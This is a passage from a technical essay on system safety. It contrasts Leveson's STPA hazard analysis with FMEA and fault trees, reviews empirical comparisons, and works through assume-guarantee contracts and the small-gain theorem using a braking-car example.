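The stronger claim is that no method can establish a system's safety from guarantees about its components, even guarantees that state what each component assumes about the others. The lander and reactor examples can't support this claim, because they show only that particular specifications were inadequate. Better ones are easy to describe, at least in hindsight. The premise about interactions would support the stronger claim only if nobody could ever know the interactions in a complex system well enough.

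Leveson sometimes comes close to saying this. In 2004 she wrote that software lets engineers build systems whose interactions they cannot thoroughly plan, anticipate, test or guard against. But she describes such systems as "intellectually unmanageable using currently available tools," and expects better tools to be the long-run solution. Her own development process also depends on component guarantees. Engineers identify the constraints that will control the hazards and pass them to the people who build and check the components. This would have little point if a component's compliance were no evidence about the safety of the whole system.

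After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" and concluded that people should not build such systems when an accident would be catastrophic. Leveson took the term *system accident* from him but uses it differently. The accidents Perrow describes begin with separate failures that combine in unexpected ways, so they do not show that losses can occur when every part meets its specification.

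Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. They accept that redundancy and added safety devices can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also substitute a less dangerous material, loosen the coupling or fit an interlock. Some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, work even if engineers haven't identified every possible cause of an accident.

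Perrow's pessimism would be an awkward basis for the stronger claim. If nobody can foresee how the parts of a complex system will interact, then reasoning from component guarantees will miss some dangers, but so will a hazard analysis that has to identify dangerous interactions before anyone can control them. A critic who wants to reject Rushby's program but keep Leveson's needs an obstacle to reasoning up from the parts that does not also obstruct reasoning down from the hazards, and none of the four premises provides one.

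## How the hazard analysis STPA works and how it has been tested

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns the STAMP accident model into a procedure engineers can follow before an accident happens. The analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid and works down to particular commands, signals and beliefs. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps, and the braking car is a simple enough example to illustrate all of them.

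### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In step 1, the people with a stake in the car choose the losses to prevent. Two will do here: death or injury (L-1), and damage to the car or to something it hits (L-2). The analyst then links each hazard to the losses it can cause. For the car's two main hazards, this gives:

- **H-1:** The car comes too close to an obstacle to avoid it (L-1, L-2).
- **H-2:** The car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear (L-1, L-2).

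Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook the others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the car is driven unsafely" doesn't specify what designers should prevent. The analyst then restates each hazard as a safety constraint.

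In step 2, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The driver is at the top, with the planner below and the brake controller below that. The planner receives the car's speed and the distance estimate as feedback, and the driver's feedback includes a collision warning.

Each controller's responsibilities determine what information it needs. The planner must request braking in time, so its process model has to include distance and speed. If it must also give way to a driver who has taken over, it needs some sign that this has happened, such as the position of the pedals. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, and including a command or feedback in it does not imply that the command is obeyed or the feedback arrives. According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers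 that can send conflicting commands to the same component. In this example, the driver may press the accelerator while the planner is requesting braking.

### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

In step 3, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. For the planner's braking request, they include:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
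|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not request braking as the car approaches a stationary obstacle. | H-1 |
| Given | The planner requests full braking while the road ahead is clear. | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | At 20 meters per second, the planner first requests braking when the obstacle is less than 25 meters away. | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner stops requesting braking while the car is still closing on the obstacle. | H-1 |

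Each entry must state the actual conditions in the world that make the action unsafe. "The planner brakes because it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian" mixes the action with its cause, which belongs in the next step. The analyst must also keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. The first row therefore stays, even though the driver might brake when the planner does not. Each entry then becomes a constraint on the controller, which an engineer can verify in the ordinary way.

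In step 4, the analyst looks for loss scenarios by asking why a controller would take each unsafe action, and why a correct command might not have its intended effect. A broken camera could cause the unsafe action in the first row. On ice, a correct request could fail because the tires could not deliver the deceleration that the plan required.

Other scenarios involve no fault at all. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe a collision avoidance system that resets itself if the driver responds to its warning by braking. A driver who brakes harder during automatic braking also switches the system off for that encounter. Suppose the planner in our car gives way whenever the driver touches the brake pedal:

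1. The perception module estimates the distance correctly. The planner warns the driver and starts to brake.
2. The startled driver presses the pedal lightly and expects the car to do the rest.
3. The planner treats the pedal signal as a sign that the driver has taken over, and cancels its own request, as its specification requires.
4. The car slows too gently and hits the obstacle.

This is the unsafe control action in the table's last row. In the planner's process model, the driver is handling the emergency, while the driver believes the car is handling it. One remedy is to change the specification so that the planner keeps braking unless the driver brakes harder.

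### What the older methods would list

Engineers have long used two other methods for this work. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst takes each component in turn and records how it could fail, why, and with what effect. For the car, the entries would include the camera delivering no image, the perception module overestimating the distance, the planner freezing, and the brake controller applying too little pressure. The analyst usually scores each entry for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to deal with first.

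*Fault tree analysis* works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event and breaking it into causes joined by AND and OR. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) traces the method to work at Bell Laboratories on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. The analysis produces a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the unwanted event. A simple tree for our car would have "the car hits the obstacle" at the top and, below it, "the automation does not brake" and "the driver does not brake" joined by an AND. One cut set would be a failed camera and a distracted driver.

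The scenario with the light touch on the pedal fits neither branch of that tree, because the automation and the driver both brake. It would not appear as a failure in the FMEA table either, since the planner does what its specification requires. An analyst who already suspected the problem could add it to either analysis. Unlike them, STPA requires analysts to consider stopping a command too soon, and each controller's model of the situation, even if nobody suspects a problem.

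### Comparisons by STPA's developers

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison their method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while taking much less time and far fewer resources. For some of these comparisons, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA.

One of the best-known comparisons is between STPA and ARP 4761, a civil aircraft industry guideline for safety assessment that includes a worked example about an aircraft's wheel brakes. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argue in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* that the guideline's process is of limited use for modern complex aircraft. The MIT report behind the paper applied STPA to the same brakes. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the report's conclusion that STPA identified hazards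 the guideline's process had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

STPA can uncover scenarios like this one from the handbook's brake example. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero. The brake computer could then register the aircraft as stopped and not apply the brakes, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

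All three authors had a stake in the result, since Leveson created STPA and Thomas wrote the handbook with her. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied on the same mailing list that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods. Ladkin agreed that the traditional methods are not good enough, but was wary of generalizing too far from such a comparison. An example in a guideline is meant to teach a procedure, and it may be much less thorough than a manufacturer's analysis of a real aircraft.

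Another comparison used official documents instead of a teaching example. According to a summary by Sulaman and colleagues, Fleming, Leveson and others applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. This is better evidence that STPA can add to existing analyses, but again the analysts had helped to develop the method.

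### Tests by other researchers

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, at the University of Stuttgart, ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups analyzed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system, so that no group analyzed the same system twice. For each technique, they had two hours of training and then two hours to write down safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

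| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but they rest on only nine reports, one for each combination of technique and system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall," which normally means the proportion of correct answers that someone finds. They had no list of correct answers, so they divided by everything the groups had reported. The three averages add up to 100 percent, which would happen if the researchers simply added the groups' counts together, or if no two groups working on the same system found the same requirement. Either way, the column compares how many requirements the groups reported and can't show how many they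 all missed. The second column may favor STPA slightly, because the classification of requirements came partly from Leveson's book.

The experiment contradicts the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners, who took 22 minutes longer with it than with FMEA and 28 minutes longer than with fault tree analysis. STPA is still about 10 percent ahead of FMEA when the first column is divided by the time taken, so the students did not get more from it only by working longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had an interest in STPA because they developed software to support it, though they did not invent it. They did not tell the students what they expected to find.

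Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car much like the one in our example, with a radar, a camera, automatic braking and a driver who can intervene. They did this partly because STPA's developers had run the earlier comparisons. One researcher analyzed the system with STPA. A second, a consultant with long experience in software testing, then applied FMEA without looking at the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time.

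The STPA analysis found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21. Together they found 30 distinct hazards. The paper's table matching the two lists shows 11 that only the STPA analysis found and eight that only the FMEA found. (The text gives nine for STPA, apparently because two of STPA's broader hazards each match two FMEA entries.) Both analyses found many software errors, although STPA's advocates had said the older methods could not. Only the STPA analysis found component interaction hazards that the other analysis missed, and it described causes in more detail. But the FMEA's eight extra hazards are direct evidence against the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

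Two of those eight were failures in switching between automatic and manual braking. The FMEA analyst gave both a risk score of 80 out of 125, the highest in the table, and attributed them to software defects. The STPA analyst considered the signal with which a braking driver resets the system, but rated the danger of a wrong reset as negligible because automatic braking would prevent a collision if everything else worked. But the reset cancels the automatic braking. Leveson and Thomas's rule about safeguards is meant to prevent this kind of reasoning, but the study used an earlier description of the method. Neither analysis listed any hazard involving human error. The researchers suggest that the system may not involve much human input, but the light touch on the pedal is human input and could cause a crash in a system like theirs.

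Methods can also be compared by how usable engineers would find them. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to automatic emergency braking and judges them with a model of how people accept new technology. It discusses combining the methods as well as choosing between them. The German car industry also seems to be moving toward combining methods. A December 2025 guide from its association, VDA (2025), lists STPA alongside FMEA, fault trees and several other techniques.

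None of these studies had an independent list of the problems there were to find. MIT's *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025) describes a project designed to address this. Specialists from aviation regulators learn STPA in a short course and apply it to systems already approved through the standard process. A separate team collects records of what has gone wrong with those systems in service, and the specialists compare both the STPA results and the standard analysis with those events. According to the FAA, the participants came from the American, European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency. They have less reason than STPA's developers to favor the method. Service records are still an incomplete check, because a rare hazard may not yet have caused an event.

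### Analysts, completeness and probability

A common objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. The misjudged reset signal is an example, though FMEA and fault trees also depend on the analyst. Pettersson, Axelsson and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP Tools for Analyzing System of Systems Risks*, add that little software supports STAMP analyses and that a thorough one takes expertise. Leveson and Thomas reply in part that the steps overlap, so an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback in step 2 should still find the same problem in step 4. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the car study had two teams apply STPA to the same system, so neither can show how much results vary between analysts.

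There is also no proof that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete," and as a classification this is plausible. A controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But there is no such limit on the contexts in which a command might be unsafe. Suppose the planner brakes for a stopped car ahead and leaves our car standing on a railway crossing. This action falls under the type "given," but nothing in the method makes the analyst think of the crossing, and neither H-1 nor H-2 describes a car stopped in the path of a train. An analyst who does think of it can go back and add a hazard, as the handbook recommends. Leveson and Thomas also note that the control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two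 components are or how a fire might spread.

Supporters can answer that no other hazard analysis comes with a proof of completeness either. STPA records which commands and types of unsafe control action the analyst considered, and its fixed sentence structure lets analysts write those actions in formal logic. Thomas's new procedure is also meant to help reviewers find missing scenarios. These are good reasons to use STPA. It can supply better requirements, but it can't prove that they are enough for safety, which is a version of the problem that Leveson finds in verification.

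A harder objection to answer is that STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Sulaman and colleagues also found no step in it for ranking risks. Leveson and Thomas let analysts rank results by the losses they could lead to, but they distrust probabilities for software and people, whose errors are not random as wear in a metal part may be. They also cite a battery manufacturer who calculated that cells in an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. FMEA's scores can mislead as well. In the car study, an attacker posing as a sensor got the highest severity rating but a total of only 15 out of 125, because the analyst thought an attack very unlikely.

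Some design decisions can't be made without numbers, even though bad estimates are a reason to use them carefully. If the planner in our car brakes at the first sign of an obstacle, the car will hit fewer obstacles but brake more often on a clear road. STPA identifies both hazards but doesn't show where to set the threshold for braking. That depends partly on how often the perception module makes each kind of mistake and how often another vehicle is close behind. Engineers can add probabilities separately. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) studies how to use STPA in such an assessment, with the backup cooling system for a refueling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant as the test case.

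### What learned modules require

Engineers increasingly use STPA on systems that contain learned modules, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends it to the most capable general-purpose AI models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the earlier work, narrowing 144 papers to the 31 that combined STPA with machine learning. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common subject.

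The survey identified two gaps. First, most of the studies analyzed only the finished system in operation. According to the survey's table, just two of the 31 also modeled its development, although a learned module's faults may come from its training data or the way its developers trained it. Second, every study treated the learned module as a single block, with no account of what happened inside.

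Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps, and try it on an emergency braking system trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. DeepSTPA adds the developers to the control structure, so designing the reward becomes a control action. That action is unsafe if, for example, the reward leaves out a secondary goal. For our car, the reward might favor avoiding obstacles but not penalize braking on a clear road. The addition fits STAMP well because Leveson already draws control structures for both development and operation. The survey suggests that analysts had seldom used the development structure for learned systems.

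Treating the network's layers as controllers is less convincing. One of the unsafe control actions in the study is that a layer samples the camera image too coarsely and loses information. The corresponding constraint is that the sampling must not be too coarse, but nobody can tell where that limit lies without checking what the whole module does. Leveson and Thomas also reserve the word "control" for purposeful decisions made to achieve a goal, which fits a developer much better than a layer. The evidence for DeepSTPA is also thin. Qi and colleagues compared it with an existing STPA of emergency braking and rated their own method "comprehensive" and the original "partial," but gave no count of hazards. They also rated their method slower and more difficult.

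A constraint on the output of the car's perception module is more useful than one on its layers. Once the designers have chosen the planner's braking threshold, STPA can lead them to require that the module never overestimate the distance by more than three meters. They then need testing or proof to establish whether a trained network meets that requirement on real roads.

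## What a contract proves about a combined system

A three-meter limit on the perception module's error helps only if the planner leaves room for an error that large. A *contract* states both what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its environment.

The idea of a contract comes from programming, where Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare began in the late 1960s to attach pairs of conditions to programs. If the first condition holds before the program runs, the second holds afterwards. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces how later researchers extended this to systems that interact continuously with their surroundings, such as brakes. Much of the interest in contracts comes from companies that assemble products from other firms' parts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) says that a component's interface description generally omits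 information that other engineers need to build parts that work safely with it. A contract should state those hidden assumptions and settle who is responsible for each.

### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

In contract theory, a *behavior* is a history of a system that gives the value of every variable at every moment. A component *M* is the set of behaviors it allows. When two components work together, only the behaviors that both allow can occur, so the combination is the intersection *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂.

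A contract is a pair *C* = (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviors. The assumption *A* contains the histories in which the environment does what the component needs. The guarantee *G* contains those in which the component does its job. *M* satisfies the contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

A component satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. Replacing *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* contains every behavior outside *A*, therefore does not change which components satisfy the contract. The resulting contract is called the *saturated* form of the original.

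Under this definition, a component that allows no behavior at all, such as a model whose equations contradict each other, satisfies every contract. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) points out this odd consequence and therefore adds conditions to ensure that the component and its environment have at least one behavior in common.

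A contract *C* = (*A*, *G*) *refines* another, *C*′ = (*A*′, *G*′), when

*A*′ ⊆ *A*  and  *G* ∪ ¬*A* ⊆ *G*′ ∪ ¬*A*′.

A contract that refines another works in at least the same environments and allows no behavior that the other forbids. If a carmaker asks for brakes that deliver a deceleration of at least 6 meters per second squared on a dry road, a supplier who guarantees 7 on any paved road, wet or dry, offers a refinement. A supplier who guarantees 9, but only on a dry road with warm tires, does not, because the carmaker's contract doesn't assume warm tires.

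### Composing two contracts

For two saturated contracts, *C*₁ = (*A*₁, *G*₁) and *C*₂ = (*A*₂, *G*₂), the composition is

*C*₁ ∥ *C*₂ = ((*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂), *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

The second entry requires the combined system to deliver both guarantees. The first allows every behavior that meets both assumptions, as well as every behavior in which one of the guarantees fails. Components that satisfy their contracts never produce behaviors of the second kind, so including them is harmless. Including them also lets one component's guarantee satisfy the other's assumption.

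Take the perception module and the planner. Let *W* be the behaviors with clear weather, *D* those in which the module detects the obstacle in time, and *B* those in which the planner requests braking in time. The module guarantees *D* assuming *W*, and the planner guarantees *B* assuming *D*. In saturated form the guarantees are *D* ∪ ¬*W* and *B* ∪ ¬*D*, and the formula gives the combined assumption

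(*W* ∩ *D*) ∪ (*W* ∩ ¬*D*) ∪ (*D* ∩ ¬*B*) = *W* ∪ (*D* ∩ ¬*B*).

The last term describes a planner that ignores a detected obstacle. A planner that satisfies its contract never does this, so the term drops out and leaves *W*. The planner's assumption about detection is no longer needed, and the pair guarantees both detection and a braking request as long as the weather is clear.

An engineer then checks that each component satisfies its contract and, separately, that the composition of these contracts refines the contract for the whole system. If both checks succeed, the assembled system satisfies its contract. Incer Romeo describes how a manufacturer can use this to give contracts to suppliers who work independently.

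Components can also rely on each other. If one guarantees *p* assuming *q*, and another guarantees *q* assuming *p*, then under certain technical conditions the pair guarantees both. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) explains that these conditions are needed because of *circularity*. Without them, both components could break their guarantees at once and still satisfy their contracts, because each one's failure makes the other's assumption false. The braking car's contracts avoid this problem if each part relies only on the parts before it.

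### The braking car at 90 km/h

Suppose the car now travels at up to 25 meters per second (90 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, and its parts have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Clear weather | It reports the obstacle while it is still at least 60 meters away. |
| Planner | A report from the perception module | It has full braking under way within 0.3 seconds of the report. |
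| Brake controller | A request for full braking, on a dry road | It slows the car by at least 6 meters per second squared until the car stops. |

At 25 meters per second, the car covers 7.5 meters during the reaction time. It then needs *v*²/2*a*, or 625/12 = 52.1 meters, to stop. The total is

7.5 + 52.1 = 59.6 meters,

so the car stops with about 40 centimeters to spare. None of the three contracts mentions stopping before the obstacle, but together with the equations of motion they imply it. They do so under the assumptions that no component takes care of: clear weather, a dry road, a speed of at most 25 meters per second, a stationary obstacle, and a driver who does not press the accelerator.

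Now suppose the sky has cleared after a shower but the road is still wet, and the brakes deliver only 5 meters per second squared. The car needs 7.5 + 62.5 = 70 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 meters per second, or 36 km/h. The perception module and the planner have done what their contracts require, and so has the brake controller, because its contract requires nothing on a wet road.

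The Mars lander was lost in the same way, but the car's combined contract includes the words "on a dry road", where anyone who plans to sell the car in a rainy country can see them. The calculation also shows that detecting obstacles at 70 meters would fix the problem, as would limiting the car to 23 meters per second (83 km/h) when the road is wet.

An engineer can also use the same calculation to find what a missing component must do. If the perception module and the planner are already fixed, the brakes have 52.5 meters in which to stop the car, so they must provide a deceleration of at least 625/105 = 5.95 meters per second squared. Contract theorists call this requirement the *quotient*, which is the least demanding contract for a missing component that still makes the whole system satisfy its own contract.

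### An answer to the weaker claim

Anyone who uses contracts can accept the weaker claim that verifying the three components one by one would not show that the car stops in time. The second job, checking that the contracts fit together, is needed because verifying each component is not enough. When setting out the problems that contracts should address, Incer Romeo cites Leveson's examples of software-related errors and quotes an argument about accidents that arise from interactions among components. So the weaker claim is a good objection to verifying only the components, but not to using contracts.

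A recent experiment shows how much the second job can matter. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that had to cross a worker's path, stay at least 40 centimeters from the worker and stop at a dock. The robot's perception, localization and drive were fixed, but it still needed a local controller to set its speed and turning. They tested 384 possible controller designs against two requirements. The first covered only the robot's mission and assumed that the other components' reports were exact and up to date. The second, which they derived from the quotient, allowed for the other components' errors and also required the controller to respect those components' assumptions.

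The mission-only requirement allowed 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe when the neighboring components performed only as well as their contracts required. The derived requirement allowed 12, all of them safe. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the difference. In 30 standard simulated runs, one of the 88 unsafe designs never came too close to the worker. When the researchers searched for conditions near the limits of the neighbors' contracts, the same design came too close in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 14 centimeters.

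Another controller violated an assumption of the localization component, which guarantees an accurate position at rest only if the robot has been turning slowly before it stops. The controller spun the robot too fast before docking, but it passed every test that checked only the mission. In all nine full simulations, the robot reported that it had docked while it was still 26 centimeters away. Damera and colleagues prove that a test can't reliably catch such a fault if it checks only the mission and uses idealized versions of the other components, because those versions have no assumptions to violate.

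The derived requirement was also stricter than necessary. At least 24 designs on the menu were safe, so the requirement rejected at least half of the safe ones. The experiment also doesn't show that engineers need formulas. When the researchers gave a language model a plain description of the task that included every neighbor's limits, it chose a safe design. That was a single choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply stating the neighbors' assumptions. Computing the requirement also lets engineers recompute it when a neighbor's contract changes, which would help with what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, provided that someone updates the contract.

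### What software can compute

It is practical to compose three simple contracts by hand, but not many long ones. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended a program called Pacti to contracts about events over time, such as "the car always keeps its distance" or "it moves again and again." In one of their examples, a slow vehicle with emergency braking follows the speed that a supervisor chooses.

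The program found a conflict that appears in neither contract alone. When an obstacle is between 15 and 20 meters away, the supervisor may tell the vehicle to keep moving at less than 2 meters per second. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 meters per second. The program therefore added an assumption to the combined contract: when no warning is active, the obstacle is at least 20 meters away. But the supervisor's contract already assumes that no warning is active beyond 15 meters. Together, the two assumptions mean that the measured distance never lies between 15 and 20 meters. No real road can ensure that, so an engineer reading the result can see that one of the contracts has to change.

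The program took less than a second on this example, but larger problems can take much longer because it has to eliminate the variables that components use only among themselves. On one family of test problems, it took 0.06 seconds with two such variables, 27 seconds with six and more than ten minutes with eight. On another family, it took less than a second with up to eight such variables. The program's answers are sound, but it sometimes returns a weaker guarantee or a stricter requirement than the exact one to keep them in a manageable form.

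Other methods help engineers find compatible contracts. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) starts with two subsystems that disturb each other. Its algorithm calculates the largest disturbance the first can tolerate and requires the second to keep its disturbance below that limit. It then does the same in the other direction, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If it finishes, the two contracts are compatible.

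### What the proof takes as given

The braking calculation derives a property of the whole car from guarantees about its parts, so the stronger claim is false if it means that such a derivation is impossible. Its defenders must instead argue that engineers cannot supply everything the proof requires. Such a proof requires at least three things that the algebra of contracts does not provide.

A combined contract proves only the properties it lists. The contract for the braking car covers the first of its two main hazards but does not rule out the second, hard braking on a clear road. Incer Romeo writes that contracts "begin to exist after modeling decisions about components have been effected." If nobody thought of a property or of a way for one part to affect another, composing the contracts will not reveal it.

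Engineers also have to choose which variables a contract mentions. In the standard theory, a component's contract can mention only the component's own inputs and outputs, so a brake controller's contract cannot mention how wet the road is if the controller has no input for it. Westman and Nyberg object that this is too narrow for safety. They cite ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which requires engineers to define hazards by what they can observe at the level of the vehicle. Westman and Nyberg's theory lets a contract refer to variables in the environment, but engineers still have to decide which ones matter.

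The variables must also have the same meaning in every contract that uses them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning as it passes between components. Two contracts may pass a compatibility check even if they give the aircraft signal "flaps extended" different meanings.

Finally, the outermost assumptions have to be true. A proof that the car stops on a dry road does not cover a wet one. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on systems that combine computers with physical processes. They labeled each assumption by subject, allowing more than one label. About 54 percent of the labels concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception, although safety was the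 most common kind of guarantee. The 8.5 percent is probably a little low, because some papers may have built their perception assumptions into a larger model. Li and colleagues still conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

The braking car's 60-meter detection distance is the hardest guarantee to establish, because the perception module is learned. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a *perception contract*, which gives a set of possible outputs for each true state of the system. The module's actual output must always lie in that set, at least in a stated part of the environment. For an obstacle 60 meters away, the set might contain every estimate from 57 to 63 meters. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and aircraft landing, but data from some roads cannot guarantee what the module will do on others.

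Another approach is to accept that a learned module will sometimes fail. *ScenicProver* (2025) measures the probability that a system's behavior satisfies a contract. If the perception module misses its 60-meter guarantee in at most one encounter in 1,000, and the other contracts and assumptions always hold, the car stops in time in at least 999 of 1,000. This probability can be misleading because a behavior also satisfies a contract when the assumption is false. A module that assumes clear weather would get a perfect score if every test took place in fog.

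## Properties lost when verified components are combined

Besides contracts, engineers use shorter descriptions of components, such as "stable," "secure" or "free of deadlock." Several important properties of this kind can be lost when components are combined, so a system built from secure parts may not be secure. The reasons differ from one property to the next.

### What carries over

Suppose the planner in the braking car never requests a deceleration of more than 9 meters per second squared, whatever the other components do. Connecting it to another component can't change that. Combining components intersects their sets of behaviors, so a new one can remove behaviors but never add any. If every behavior of *M*₁ has the property *P*, then

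*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ⊆ *M*₁ ⊆ *P*,

and the combined system has it too. This works for any property that someone could check by looking at one execution at a time, as long as the component guarantees it in every environment.

The argument assumes that components affect each other only through the variables in the model. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* names two other routes. Components may share a processor, memory or data line, or they may interact through the machine they control. Aircraft designers close the first route with *partitioning*, which stops one function from writing to another's memory or using up the other's processor time. A fixed schedule stops a faulty unit from flooding the data line. Partitioning doesn't close the second route, since two perfectly separated controllers can still accelerate and brake the same car at once.

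The argument also does not show that the combined system can keep running. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, describe a component whose state changes at a rate equal to its input and whose output is the square of its state. It can run forever with any continuous input. If its output is fed back as its input and its state starts at 1, the state at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. If the theory counted only executions that last forever, the connected system would have none, so it would trivially satisfy every property.

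### Two stable components in a loop

In one common sense of the word, a component is *stable* if a bounded input always produces a bounded output. Take two components that each multiply their input by a constant, where *d* is a disturbance from outside:

*y* = 0.8*x*  and  next *x* = 1.5*y* + *d*.

Both are stable. Connected in a loop, they give

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *d*.

A single disturbance now grows by 20 percent at every step. After 20 steps it is about 38 times its original size.

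Both components still meet their guarantees: the first multiplies its input by 0.8, and the second by 1.5. But each component's output is guaranteed to be bounded only if its input is bounded, and in the loop each one's input depends on the other's output.

Control theorists can use the *small-gain theorem* to show that this mutual dependence is harmless. A component's *gain* is the largest factor by which it can amplify its input, and signals stay bounded if the product of the gains around the loop is less than 1. If the second component multiplied by 1.1 instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.88. With a disturbance of at most 1, an *x* that starts no larger than 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, would never exceed that limit, because its next value would be at most 0.88 × 8.3 + 1, which is also about 8.3.

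Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, express this reasoning as contracts. A *parametric contract* is a family of contracts, one for each value of a parameter. For the loop above, the family would guarantee that if *x* stays within *p*, its next value stays within 0.88*p* + 1. An engineer who knows some limit on *x* can then derive a tighter one. Starting from 100, the limits are 89, then about 79, falling toward 8.3. With a product of 1.2, they would be 121, 146 and rising, so the method would prove nothing useful. Al Khatib and Zamani (2020), in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, extend the approach to controller design for any number of components, and their theorem requires this sequence of parameters to converge.

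The contract version also covers properties other than boundedness. Kim and colleagues use it to certify that two connected stretches of freeway will have intermittent congestion. But the reasoning has to start from a limit that already holds. Saoud and colleagues point out that the main result of Kim and colleagues gets this limit by assuming that at least one component meets a contract whatever the others do. This assumption avoids the circularity, which Saoud and colleagues consider the main difficulty. They instead require each component to keep its guarantee for at least a moment longer than its assumption has held, so that no component can be the first to fail.

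A stable loop can fail the small-gain test, because the test depends only on the size of each response, not its direction. Suppose a quantity *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *w*, and a controller sets *w* = −10*x*. The gains are 1 and 10, so the loop fails the test. But the controller always pushes *x* back toward zero, so *x* changes at the rate −11*x* and settles faster than it would without the controller.

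Engineers also may not be able to tell from a failed test what to change. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) raises this problem with an earlier method that relied on a similar condition. Another earlier method searches for a single mathematical function that certifies the whole system, but the search must treat all the components at once and requires a lot of computation when there are many of them.

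### Stable cars in an unstable line

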